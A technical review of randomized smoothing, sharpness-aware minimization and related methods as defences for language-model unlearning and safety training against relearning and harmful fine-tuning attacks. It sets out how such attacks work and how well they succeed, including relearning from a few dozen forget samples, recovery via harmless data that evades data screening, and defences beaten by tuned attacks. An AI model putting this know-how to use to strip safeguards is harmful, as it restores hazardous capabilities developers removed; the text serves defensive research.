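# Randomized smoothing as a defence against fine-tuning attacks on language models

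## Fine-tuning attacks and what noise on the weights is meant to prevent

Randomized smoothing replaces a function with its average over random noise added to one of its arguments. It was first used in optimization. Researchers later added the noise to a classifier's inputs, which let them prove that small changes to an input could not alter the result. More recently, they have added it to the weights of language models to protect against fine-tuning attacks. In such an attack, someone continues a model's training to strip out its safeguards or restore knowledge that its developer removed.

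A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an optimizer changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on an already trained model with a smaller, chosen set of examples.

Developers use fine-tuning to make models refuse harmful requests. The examples for this safety training pair a harmful request with a refusal. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on protecting fine-tuning services, gives the example of a question about making a bomb followed by an apology. In unlearning, a more ambitious method, the developer tries to remove the knowledge itself, so that a user who gets past the refusals still finds nothing useful. Both methods work by training the model, and further training can undo them.

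### The unlearning objective, NPO and RMU

The exact way to make a model forget something is to retrain it from scratch without the data in question. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, call this too costly to be practical, especially when removal requests keep arriving. Practical methods start from the trained weights and adjust them. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, whose experiments supply most of the direct evidence on weight noise as a defence, write the task as

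$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta \mid D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta \mid D_r)$$

where θ stands for the weights. The forget set $D_f$ holds the data whose influence should go, and the retain set $D_r$ the data on which the model should stay good. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has unlearned. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss, and the number λ, zero or larger, sets how much it counts. Without the retain term, wrecking the model altogether would count as a perfect solution.

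The obvious forget loss is the training loss with its sign flipped, a method called gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that it tends to quickly reduce the model's general performance to zero and turn its output to gibberish. They attribute this to the loss having no lower bound. Even after the model has stopped giving an unwanted answer, the gradient for that answer does not shrink and keeps changing the weights.

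Their replacement, negative preference optimization (NPO), comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. NPO drops the better answers and treats every text in the forget set as a worse one. Its loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

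The fraction is the probability of the forget text y, given its prompt x, under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. As the fraction approaches zero, the loss levels off at zero, so training pushes less on texts the model has already unlearned. The parameter β controls how soon this happens, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. On TOFU, a synthetic test built on biographies of 200 invented authors, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results even when unlearning half of the data or more, while earlier methods did poorly at a tenth.

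Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, rather than on its output probabilities as NPO does. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes how training on forget texts drives the activations at one chosen layer towards a random direction, while a penalty on retain texts keeps them close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. Only a few layers need to change. Fan and colleagues updated layers 5, 6 and 7 of a 32-layer model, and they suspect that this is a weakness, since an attacker can train all 32.

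Papers use the names CUT and RMU inconsistently. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called CUT, which takes its direction from the difference between the activations for a prompt that casts the model as a novice and one that casts it as an expert. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats CUT and RMU as two names for one method, although RMU uses a random direction.

### Tests of forgetting and of what remains

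Li and colleagues also built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the test that most of this work relies on. It consists of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions to cover the precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, and topics closely related to it, but left out the most sensitive material. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, whereas *Exploration Hacking* gives 3,668 for the released set. The smaller figure fits the breakdown in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) of about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

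A low WMDP score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails the questions probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one that passes may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge by testing their models on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy was similar on the two sets, both before and after unlearning.

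The usual test for the other half of the objective is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model that many unlearning papers use, and it scored 65.5% on the biology part of WMDP and 58.5% on MMLU. CUT lowered the biology score to 29.3% and the MMLU score to 57.0%. Although the MMLU average fell only slightly, the model lost a good deal on the topics closest to the hazard, virology and computer security.

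Fan and colleagues define *unlearning effectiveness* as one minus the accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, so higher is better. Random guessing among four answers gives an accuracy of 25%, or an effectiveness of 0.75, and there is no sense in aiming higher. Before any unlearning, Zephyr's effectiveness is about 0.35, based on Li and colleagues' figure. The useful range is therefore about 0.4 wide, and a loss of 0.1 is about a quarter of it.

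MUSE, the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, concerns copyright and privacy. Its News part asks a model to forget a set of BBC articles, and its Books part asks it to forget the Harry Potter novels while keeping what a fan wiki says about them. Lee and colleagues list six requirements:

- the model does not reproduce the text verbatim;
- it cannot answer questions about the content;
- nobody can detect that the data were ever in the training set;
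- performance on other data survives;
- the method copes with large forget sets;
- it copes with one removal request after another.

Fan and colleagues use two of the MUSE scores. Verbatim memorization gives the model the opening of a passage it was meant to forget and measures how closely its continuation overlaps with the original. Knowledge memorization measures how closely the model's answers to questions overlap with the correct answers, and on the retain set it also measures preserved ability. Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods against the full set of MUSE requirements and judged none ready for real use. NPO was among the best at removing memorized material, but it cut general performance sharply and often left traces from which an outsider could infer what the model was trained on.

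### Relearning and harmful fine-tuning

A relearning attack fine-tunes an unlearned model, often on a small part of the data it was supposed to forget. Fan and colleagues unlearned Zephyr-7B-beta with NPO and reached an unlearning effectiveness of 0.74, about the level of guessing. After they fine-tuned the model for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on 20 samples from the forget set, effectiveness fell to 0.57. With 60 samples it fell to 0.37. Measured against Li and colleagues' score for the original model, the 60-sample attack restored more than nine tenths of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. Unlearning had also lowered the model's MMLU score by about 14 points, to 0.44.

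Sixty passages are unlikely to teach a model the answers to a biosecurity exam of more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights and NPO had only blocked its expression. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of the field as a whole in their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. They distinguish between suppressing a behaviour, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting, which would leave a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They found no method that achieves true forgetting.

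Other groups have seen the same rebound with other models and relearning budgets. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a Llama-3.1-8B model unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of WMDP accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, under a modest relearning budget. Some models in that experiment regained very little, but several of these had already collapsed in their general behaviour, so low recovery can result from a broken model as well as a robust one. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), the model unlearns a tenth of its dataset and the attacker gets a random tenth of the unlearned data. NPO held up better than RMU in this test.

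The attacker may not need the forbidden data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recover the target content after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't overlap with it. A provider who screens training data for forbidden material would miss this attack.

Harmful fine-tuning tries to undo a model's safety training so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The attacker trains the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, either alone or mixed with ordinary examples. Developers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it for a harmless task. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) adds that the attacker wants the model to keep working after it starts to comply, which matters for judging defences. An attack has failed if the model produces harmful text but has lost its fluency or usefulness.

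Researchers disagree about how much compute and data to assume the attacker has. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes one GPU with 80 GB of memory and about 100 harmful samples, on the ground that anyone with far more could train or heavily rework a separate model. This assumption seems too favourable to the defender. An attacker could have well over 100 samples and still lack the resources to produce a separate model, and a defence that withstands 100 samples may fail against such an attacker.

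Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning, and searched over 40 training configurations for each pairing of model and attack. They kept only results in which the model lost at most a tenth of its score on a harder version of MMLU. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, under at least one attack. Five of the models had purpose-built defences. None of these defences trains with random noise on the weights, so the result is not direct evidence against smoothing, but it shows how a defence can fail when the attacker can tune the attack.

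### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

A defender's options depend on who holds the weights. When a developer publishes them, the attacker chooses the data, the training objective, the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps, and nobody can watch or intervene. Only measures that the developer built into the weights before release can help. Open-weight models are no longer marginal. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) reports that researchers see China's embrace of them as closing its capability gap with the United States.

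Some developers test their own models against fine-tuning attacks. In August 2025, OpenAI published *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, a study of what an adversary might do with its open model gpt-oss. The researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises. This was a far heavier attack than one epoch on sixty samples, but the resulting model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3.

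In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a dataset and the provider fine-tunes the model, choosing the optimizer and the number of steps. *Antibody* models the attack as a dataset with a certain percentage of harmful examples, which the customer may have included on purpose or by mistake. If the provider keeps the weights on its own machines, it also controls how the model runs afterwards, including whether to add noise to the weights when the model answers.

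OpenAI is closing one prominent service of this kind. Its *Deprecations* page records a notice of 7 May 2026 about changes to self-serve fine-tuning. According to a company email that a customer quoted in a forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can run new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. The distinction still matters for any company that trains on its customers' data and keeps the weights.

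### Noise in training and noise as a basis for proof

Every fine-tuning attack changes the model's weights, whatever data it uses. Fan and colleagues write the relearned model as $\theta_u + \delta$, where $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model and $\delta$ is the change that the attacker's training produces. Adding noise to the weights is a way to prepare for such changes, and it can be used in two quite different ways.

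A developer can add the noise during training. Each unlearning step then aims to reduce the forget loss averaged over random shifts of the weights. This favours weights around which the loss is flat, meaning that it stays low when they move a little. The finished model contains no added noise, so the developer can publish or host it like any other. This use of noise comes with no guarantee, because the attacker's training selects a δ that brings the knowledge back, and that δ may be much longer than any shift the noise produced. Whether flatness against random shifts helps against chosen ones is an empirical question, and the direct evidence comes mainly from Fan and colleagues' experiments.

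A provider can also add fresh noise to the weights each time the model runs and average the score over the draws. Moving the weights a short distance shifts the distribution of noisy models only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap and the average score cannot change much. This overlap yields a certificate, a proved bound on the score that holds for every change of weights up to a stated length, whatever data or optimizer produced it. The bound applies only to the noisy model. An attacker who has downloaded the weights will run them without noise, so the certificate is useful only to providers who keep control of the model. The model does not need to have been trained with noise, but the certificate has little value if the score collapses when noise is added.

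## How Gaussian noise on the weights flattens a loss

Let ℓ(θ) be any loss of a model with weights θ. Smoothing replaces it with

$$\ell_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\ell(\theta + \delta)\right]$$

The vector δ has one entry for each weight, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. To estimate the smoothed loss, one draws δ, adds it to the weights, computes the loss, and averages over many draws. Fan and colleagues smooth only the forget loss in the unlearning objective, not the retain loss.

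### Convolution

The smoothed loss at θ is a weighted average of the original loss around θ, with weights that follow a bell curve, so nearby points count most. This operation is called a convolution. The averages at two neighbouring points cover mostly the same region with similar weights, so the smoothed loss cannot have jumps or sharp corners.

The function |x| has such a corner at zero. Uniform noise between −u and u gives a simpler formula than Gaussian noise. The smoothed function is x²/(2u) + u/2 for x between −u and u, and |x| everywhere else. Smoothing replaces the corner with a parabola of curvature 1/u and raises the value at zero from 0 to u/2, so a larger u reduces the curvature but increases the error.

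Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright (2012), in *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization*, worked out this trade-off for functions of d variables. They assumed that the function is convex, or bowl-shaped, and that its slope never exceeds some constant L. For Gaussian noise they proved that

$$\ell(\theta) \le \ell_\sigma(\theta) \le \ell(\theta) + L\sigma\sqrt{d}, \qquad \|\nabla \ell_\sigma(\theta) - \nabla \ell_\sigma(\theta')\| \le \frac{L}{\sigma}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

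The left-hand statement limits how far smoothing moves the function, and the right-hand one limits how fast the gradient can change. Raising σ loosens the first limit and tightens the second. The product of the two constants is L²√d for any σ, and Duchi and colleagues proved that for some functions it can't be reduced by more than a constant factor.

The √d appears because the typical length of the noise vector is σ√d. For a model with 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000, so noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 on each weight moves the model a distance of about 84.

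The loss of a neural network is not convex, and near a local maximum averaging lowers the loss instead of raising it. The rest of the result needs only the limit L on the slope. The smoothed loss still stays within Lσ√d of the original on either side, and its gradient still changes gradually. A usable value of L is hard to find for a whole language model, but certificates are possible because a benchmark score that always lies between 0 and 1 doesn't need one.

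Duchi and colleagues smoothed a function to make it easier to minimize, and they shrank the noise during optimization so that they ended up minimizing the original function. Unlearning instead minimizes the average itself. The convolution argument shows only that this averaged loss is smooth, but the developer releases the weights without noise and the attacker fine-tunes on the original loss. The released model therefore benefits only if minimizing the average leads to weights where the original loss is also flat.

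### The second-order form

A Taylor expansion shows when it does. For a small shift δ,

$$\ell(\theta + \delta) \approx \ell(\theta) + \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian describes curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature along it: large in a narrow valley, near zero on a plain, negative over a hilltop.

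Now average over the noise. The term δᵀg drops out, because each entry of δ is positive as often as negative. The last term is a sum of products $H_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$ over all pairs of weights. For two different weights the draws are independent, so the product averages to zero. For a weight paired with itself, $\delta_i^2$ averages to σ². Only the diagonal of H survives:

$$\ell_\sigma(\theta) \approx \ell(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

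The trace tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so noise adds a penalty on total curvature. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) omits the factor of one half from the penalty, which matters only when comparing noise scales between papers.

Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, tested the approximation on networks fine-tuned in three settings. They added Gaussian noise to the finished weights 100 times and compared the average rise in the loss with the rise predicted from the trace of the Hessian. The error was under 3%. They measured an ordinary training loss, so the figure may not hold for a forget loss or for much larger noise, where the higher terms of the expansion matter more.

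Differentiating the formula gives the direction in which noisy training moves the weights:

$$\nabla \ell_\sigma(\theta) \approx g + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

If the loss is exactly quadratic, H is the same everywhere, so the penalty is constant and its gradient is zero. The noise then changes neither the average path of training nor the location or curvature of the minimum. It can help only where curvature varies, by steering the weights towards regions of lower curvature.

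The two-weight loss ℓ(x, y) = ½(1 + x²)y² shows how noise steers training towards flatter minima. The loss is zero along the line y = 0, which is the floor of a valley. The curvature across the valley is 1 + x², so the valley is widest at x = 0. Ordinary gradient descent stops wherever it reaches the floor. With noise on both weights, the smoothed loss along the floor is ½σ²(1 + x² + σ²), which slopes gently down towards x = 0, so training drifts along the floor to the widest point.

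The drift is slow. At x = 1 with σ = 0.01, the gradient along the floor is 0.0001. A real training run typically takes one draw of the noise per step instead of computing the average, and uses the gradient at θ + δ, which is g + Hδ plus smaller terms. The Hδ term averages out over many steps, but in a single step it is proportional to σ, whereas the gradient along the floor is proportional to σ². In the valley, Hδ is a random push of about 0.02 from side to side, 200 times the gradient along the floor.

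In their work on noise stability, Zhang and colleagues suspected that this randomness was hiding the benefit of the penalty. They fine-tuned an image classifier on three datasets, and adding noise before each gradient computation barely changed the test accuracy:

| Training | Aircraft | Indoor scenes | Retinal disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 59.8% | 76.0% | 61.7% |
| One noisy gradient per step | 60.4% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
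| Paired noise | 62.3% | 77.4% | 66.6% |

In the last row of the comparison, the researchers used every draw twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted, and averaged the two gradients. The terms Hδ and −Hδ cancel, but the curvature penalty is the same for both and remains. They also averaged over several draws. A single pair requires two gradient computations per step instead of one. Overall, they reported reductions of 15.8% in the trace of the Hessian and 9.7% in its largest eigenvalue. Their goal was accuracy on new images rather than resistance to relearning, but the comparison suggests that noise added in the simplest way may flatten the loss much less than the formula predicts.

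*Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reviews several other derivations of the trace penalty, including one by Orvieto and colleagues for anticorrelated noise, in which successive perturbations partly cancel each other.

The gradient of the smoothed loss also has an exact form that contains no derivative of the original loss:

$$\nabla \ell_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\,\ell(\theta + \delta)\right]$$

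The smoothed loss is an average over random shifts of the weights, so it can be estimated by trying some shifts and recording the loss at each. Zeroth-order optimizers use such loss values to estimate the gradient, and so smooth the loss as a by-product. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory as Fan and colleagues' work, uses this link to argue that these optimizers settle in "harder-to-disturb basins". Because the gradient estimates are noisy and the unlearning is less precise, the paper combines zeroth-order steps with ordinary gradient steps.

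### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM to make models more accurate on data they were not trained on. Where smoothing takes the average loss in a neighbourhood, SAM takes the highest:

$$\ell^{\mathrm{SAM}}(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\ \ell(\theta + \delta)$$

The number ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Finding the exact maximum over billions of weights is too expensive, so Foret and colleagues replaced the loss with its first-order approximation ℓ(θ) + δᵀg. Among all shifts of length at most ρ, the one that makes δᵀg largest points straight along the gradient at full length, δ = ρg/‖g‖. For this shift, δᵀg equals ρ‖g‖²/‖g‖, or ρ‖g‖, and so

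$$\ell^{\mathrm{SAM}}(\theta) \approx \ell(\theta) + \rho\,\|g\|$$

Averaging over random noise cancels the first-order term in the expansion of the loss, so to leading order noise penalizes the curvature of the loss. SAM penalizes the slope instead, because the first-order term does not cancel when the perturbation is chosen in the worst direction.

Curvature enters SAM through the derivative of ‖g‖, which is Hv, where H is the Hessian and v = g/‖g‖ is the direction of the gradient. A training step therefore follows g + ρHv. The practical algorithm approximates this without computing H. It calculates the gradient, moves a distance ρ along it, calculates the gradient again at the new point, and applies this second gradient to the original weights. Foret and colleagues left out a further correction for how the worst shift changes with the weights. When they included it, performance got worse.

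Fan and colleagues conclude from the same algebra that SAM drives the length of Hv to zero and so reduces curvature. The algebra does not fully support this conclusion. Training on the penalized loss converges where g + ρHv = 0, so the length of Hv is ‖g‖/ρ, which goes to zero only if the gradient does. At an exact minimum, the gradient and the penalty ρ‖g‖ are both zero whatever the curvature, so we cannot tell from the formula alone which of two minima SAM will favour.

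Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, answered this for a very small radius and learning rate, and for losses whose minima form a continuous surface:

| Method | Curvature it lowers among equally good minima |
|---|---|
| Minimizing the average loss over random directions | The sum of all curvatures (the trace) |
| Minimizing the loss in the worst direction | The largest |
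| Minimizing the loss one step up the gradient | The smallest that is not zero |
| SAM's actual update, whole dataset at each step | The largest |
| SAM's actual update, one example at each step | The sum of all curvatures |

SAM's formula appears to correspond to the third row. Taken literally, it would be nearly useless as a defence, since it would not flatten the sharp directions. SAM avoids this problem through a side effect of its update rule. Late in training, the gradient lines up with the direction of highest curvature, so the step up the gradient becomes a step in the worst direction. This happens with the full dataset and with single examples, but Wen and colleagues note that it is not guaranteed with the mini-batches of intermediate size that most developers use. The common description of SAM as protection against the worst direction is therefore accurate as an aim, but only partly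 proved for the algorithm people run.

### Average flatness and worst-case flatness

Consider a model with 1,000 weights at an exact minimum of its loss. The curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.1 in each of the other 999, so the trace is 100 + 99.9, or 199.9. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 raises the loss on average by

$$\frac{0.01^2}{2} \times 199.9 \approx 0.01$$

The typical length of this noise is 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.316. A step of the same length along the sharp direction raises the loss by

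$$\frac{1}{2} \times 0.316^2 \times 100 \approx 5$$

which is 500 times as much. Random noise almost never comes close to this, because it spreads its length over all 1,000 directions and puts only about 0.01 into the sharp one. To produce the bad step by chance, the noise would need a draw about 32 standard deviations from its mean in that direction.

Training to raise this loss moves the weights along the sharp direction almost from the first step. Suppose the weights sit slightly off the minimum, by the same small amount ε in every direction. The gradient is then 100ε along the sharp direction and 0.1ε along each of the other 999. Those 999 components have a combined length of about 3.2ε, so the gradient points within two degrees of the sharp direction.

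Lowering the trace may or may not help against such a person. If training halves the sharp curvature to 50, the trace falls by a quarter and the damage from the bad step falls from 5 to 2.5. If training instead halves the 999 gentle curvatures to 0.05, the trace also falls by a quarter, but the damage stays at 5. The noise penalty is about the same in both cases.

Average flatness provides some protection when no curvature is negative, because the largest curvature cannot exceed the trace. The worst step of length σ√d can therefore raise the loss by at most d times the average rise under noise. In the example, this limit is 10, twice the true figure. With 7 billion weights, the limit is 7 billion times the average rise, which is too loose to be useful.

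Even this limit fails when some curvatures are negative, because curvatures of 100 and −100 add up to zero. Dauphin and colleagues explain where negative curvatures come from by splitting the Hessian into two parts. The first treats the model's outputs as linear in the weights and is never negative for the ordinary prediction loss. The second is a remainder due to the model's nonlinearity, and it can have either sign. The remainder vanishes if the model fits its data perfectly, which is why earlier analyses of noise dropped it. Unlearning is designed to make the model fit the forget text badly, so dropping the remainder is hard to justify for the prediction loss on that text.

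Dauphin and colleagues also tested whether the remainder matters in practice. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, penalizing the trace of the first part alone improved accuracy by 1.6%, while weight noise and a penalty on the full trace achieved little. They take this as evidence against the old view that weight noise and a gradient penalty are equivalent. It is also a reason for caution about using noise as a substitute for SAM that needs less compute, since SAM is closely related to the gradient penalty.

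### Does a flat forget loss resist relearning?

Fan and colleagues arrive at SAM by treating relearning as a game between attacker and defender. The attacker looks for a change δ of the unlearned weights that minimizes a relearning loss. If this loss is exactly the negative of the forget loss, minimizing one means maximizing the other, and a defender who plans for the attack solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\ \ell_f(\theta + \delta \mid D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta \mid D_r)$$

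The inner maximum is SAM's. Putting a random δ in place of the worst one gives the smoothed forget loss.

In their survey, Shankar and colleagues repeat as an established fact the explanation that NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum, so a small change to the weights reverses the unlearning. The direct evidence is a set of plots by Fan and colleagues, who moved the weights along two random directions and plotted the model's prediction loss on the forget set. The loss surface was sharp around the plain NPO model and much smoother around the models trained with SAM, noise and three related methods.

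Those plots are evidence only of average flatness. In the example with 1,000 weights, a slice along a random direction would typically show a curvature of about 0.2 and would not reveal the curvature of 100. To infer resistance from such a plot, one has to assume that the attacker's loss mirrors the forget loss, that the attack stays close to the unlearned weights, and that the average flatness also holds in the direction the attacker takes.

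**The attacker's loss.** For gradient ascent, the mirror image is exact, because ordinary fine-tuning on the forget text flips the sign of the loss back. With NPO the match is poor just where unlearning has gone furthest. The gradient of the NPO loss on a text is the gradient of the text's log-probability multiplied by

$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

where r is the probability ratio in the NPO loss. This factor approaches zero with r, but an attacker who fine-tunes on the text in the usual way has nothing like it holding back the gradient.

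Suppose β is 0.1 and unlearning has lowered the log-probability of a text by 100. The NPO loss on this text is then about 0.001. An attacker who raises the log-probability by 50 has undone half of the unlearning by that measure, but the NPO loss has risen only to 0.13, compared with 13.9 for the original model. The loss is flat here because its formula levels off, and this flatness doesn't indicate how hard the knowledge is to recover. Fan and colleagues were right to plot the prediction loss instead, but SAM and noise smooth the NPO loss during training.

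The mismatch is greater for RMU, whose forget loss measures activations at one layer. An attacker who trains the model to predict text isn't trying to maximize that loss, and could perhaps restore correct answers through later layers without raising the loss much.

The attacker's choice of data matters less. Lang and colleagues note that relearning can use retain data that resemble the forget set, and other researchers have restored knowledge with unrelated harmless text. A true maximum over every δ of length up to ρ would cover all of these attacks, since it does not depend on how the attacker found δ. But SAM only approximates this maximum with a single step up the gradient, and adding random noise involves no search for it.

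Fan and colleagues set the radius ρ to 0.01, measured over all the weights together. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, tends to move each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 7 billion weights, a single step moves the model about 0.84, more than 80 times the radius. Unless the attacker uses a far smaller learning rate or changes few weights, the first step of fine-tuning takes the model outside the region that SAM covers. The forget loss may well stay low there, but this does not follow from the min-max argument.

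*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) defines a "relearn margin" as the smallest change to the weights that makes an attack succeed, and claims that flattening the forget loss around the current weights enlarges this margin. The claim holds if the slope stays small up to the point where the knowledge returns. But a loss can be flat at the model's weights and steep a short distance away, and a penalty on the local gradient would not detect this.

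Distance also depends on how the weights are scaled. Dinh and colleagues (2017), cited by Wen and colleagues, showed that rescaling a network's weights can make it arbitrarily sharp without changing how well it performs on new data. Rescaling can create apparent flatness in the same way. If a developer stretches a loss so that every move has to be ten times as long to have the same effect, all the curvatures fall by a factor of 100, but an attacker can compensate by taking steps ten times as long.

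Average flatness also helps against weight changes that nobody chose for their effect on the forgotten knowledge. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, is one such change and can accidentally bring back unlearned text. Lang and colleagues unlearned the MUSE texts using NPO with several optimizers, then compressed the models to 4 bits. Before compression, models trained with versions of Adam that kept only 8 bits or 1 bit of the gradient had forgotten about as much as those trained with standard Adam. After compression, their unlearning held up better. Unlearning with Sophia, an optimizer that uses curvature information, held up worst. This fits the idea that imprecise training steps make a model less sensitive to imprecise weights.

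Fine-tuning attacks follow gradients, which point along sharp directions in the loss. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that models that keep their scores under random noise collapse after a small step in the worst direction, and that, for safety, harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in nearly that direction. Smoothing with noise therefore has weaker theoretical support than SAM as a defence against these attacks, because it can lower the average loss under random noise without changing the loss in the attacker's direction.

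Even so, Fan and colleagues found that noise slowed relearning in their tests, so the training must be changing something useful. It might be the depth of the forgetting rather than the flatness of the loss. To keep the forget loss low at every noisy copy of the weights, training may have to make the correct answers even less likely under the noise-free weights, and an attacker then has to raise their probability by more.

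*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) gives a bound in which depth and curvature appear separately. It tracks a margin, the log-probability of the correct token minus a soft maximum over its rivals, and proves that an attack of N steps with learning rate η can raise this margin by at most

$$\eta N G H + \tfrac{1}{2} L \eta^2 N H^2 + c$$

In this formula, H is a limit on the size of each update before the learning rate scales it, and no longer the Hessian. G limits the gradient of the margin, L limits how fast that gradient changes, and c is a small correction for the soft maximum. If the correct token starts further behind than this total, the attack fails. Curvature enters only through L, in a term with η², so when the learning rate is small, the slope G and the starting gap usually matter more. The bound is one to two orders of magnitude too pessimistic on the attacks in the paper. The limits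 H, G and L must also hold over the whole region the attack can reach.

Unlearning effectiveness does not distinguish depth from flatness. Plain NPO and all its smoothed variants score between 0.73 and 0.75 before any attack, and once a model is guessing, its accuracy no longer shows how unlikely the correct answers have become.

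## How to unlearn with noise on the weights

To unlearn with noise, a developer takes an ordinary unlearning method such as NPO and changes how each training step computes the gradient of the forget loss. Fan and colleagues give an algorithm only for SAM, but the noisy version follows directly from the smoothed forget loss.

### The training step

The developer chooses a noise scale σ, a number of noise draws K, a learning rate η and the retain weight λ, then repeats these steps:

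1. Take a batch of texts from the forget set and another from the retain set.
2. Draw K noise vectors, each with one independent Gaussian entry per weight, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. For each noise vector, add it to the current weights, compute the gradient of the forget loss, and restore the weights.
4. Average the K gradients.
5. Compute the gradient of the retain loss at the unperturbed weights and multiply it by λ.
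6. Add the two results and move the weights a short distance against the sum.

In symbols, one step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla \ell_f(\theta + \delta_k \mid D_f) + \lambda\,\nabla \ell_r(\theta \mid D_r)\right]$$

In practice, an optimizer such as Adam computes the step size from the expression in brackets. After the last step, the developer keeps θ and discards the noise.

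SAM differs only in steps 2 to 4. It computes the forget gradient at the current weights, takes a step of length ρ up that gradient, and computes a second forget gradient there, which it uses instead of the average. Plain NPO uses the forget gradient at the current weights.

With NPO, the developer adds noise only to the weights of the model being trained, not to those of the original model in the probability ratio. They can therefore compute the original model's probabilities once, before training starts.

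NPO also weights the noisy copies unequally, because the factor that shrinks its gradient as a text becomes less likely differs between copies. If β is 0.1 and the log-probability of a forget text is 100 below its original value in one copy but only 80 below in another, the factor is about seven times as large in the second copy. The average gradient therefore gives more weight to copies in which the noise has made the forget text more likely, which are the ones that most need correcting.

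Fan and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B for 125 steps with three noise draws per step, and searched perturbation sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. Each run therefore used 375 noise vectors in a space of about 7.2 billion dimensions. So few vectors can still be useful because each has a small component along every direction, so its effect on the loss depends on the total curvature.

### The noise scale

A setting of 0.01 can mean very different things for noise and for SAM. SAM's radius ρ is the length of the whole perturbation. The σ in the smoothing formula applies to each weight separately, so the typical length of the noise is

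$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.01 \times \sqrt{7.2 \times 10^9} \approx 850$$

This is 85,000 times SAM's perturbation radius of 0.01, and about as far as a thousand Adam steps in a straight line would move the weights at a learning rate of 0.00001.

Comparing lengths exaggerates the difference in one respect. Noise with σ = 0.01 typically moves the model about 0.01 along any single direction, including the one SAM would choose. This is about as far as SAM moves it in that direction, but the noise also moves it about as far in each of the billions of other directions. Using similar values for ρ and σ therefore makes some sense, although the two perturbations can affect the model very differently.

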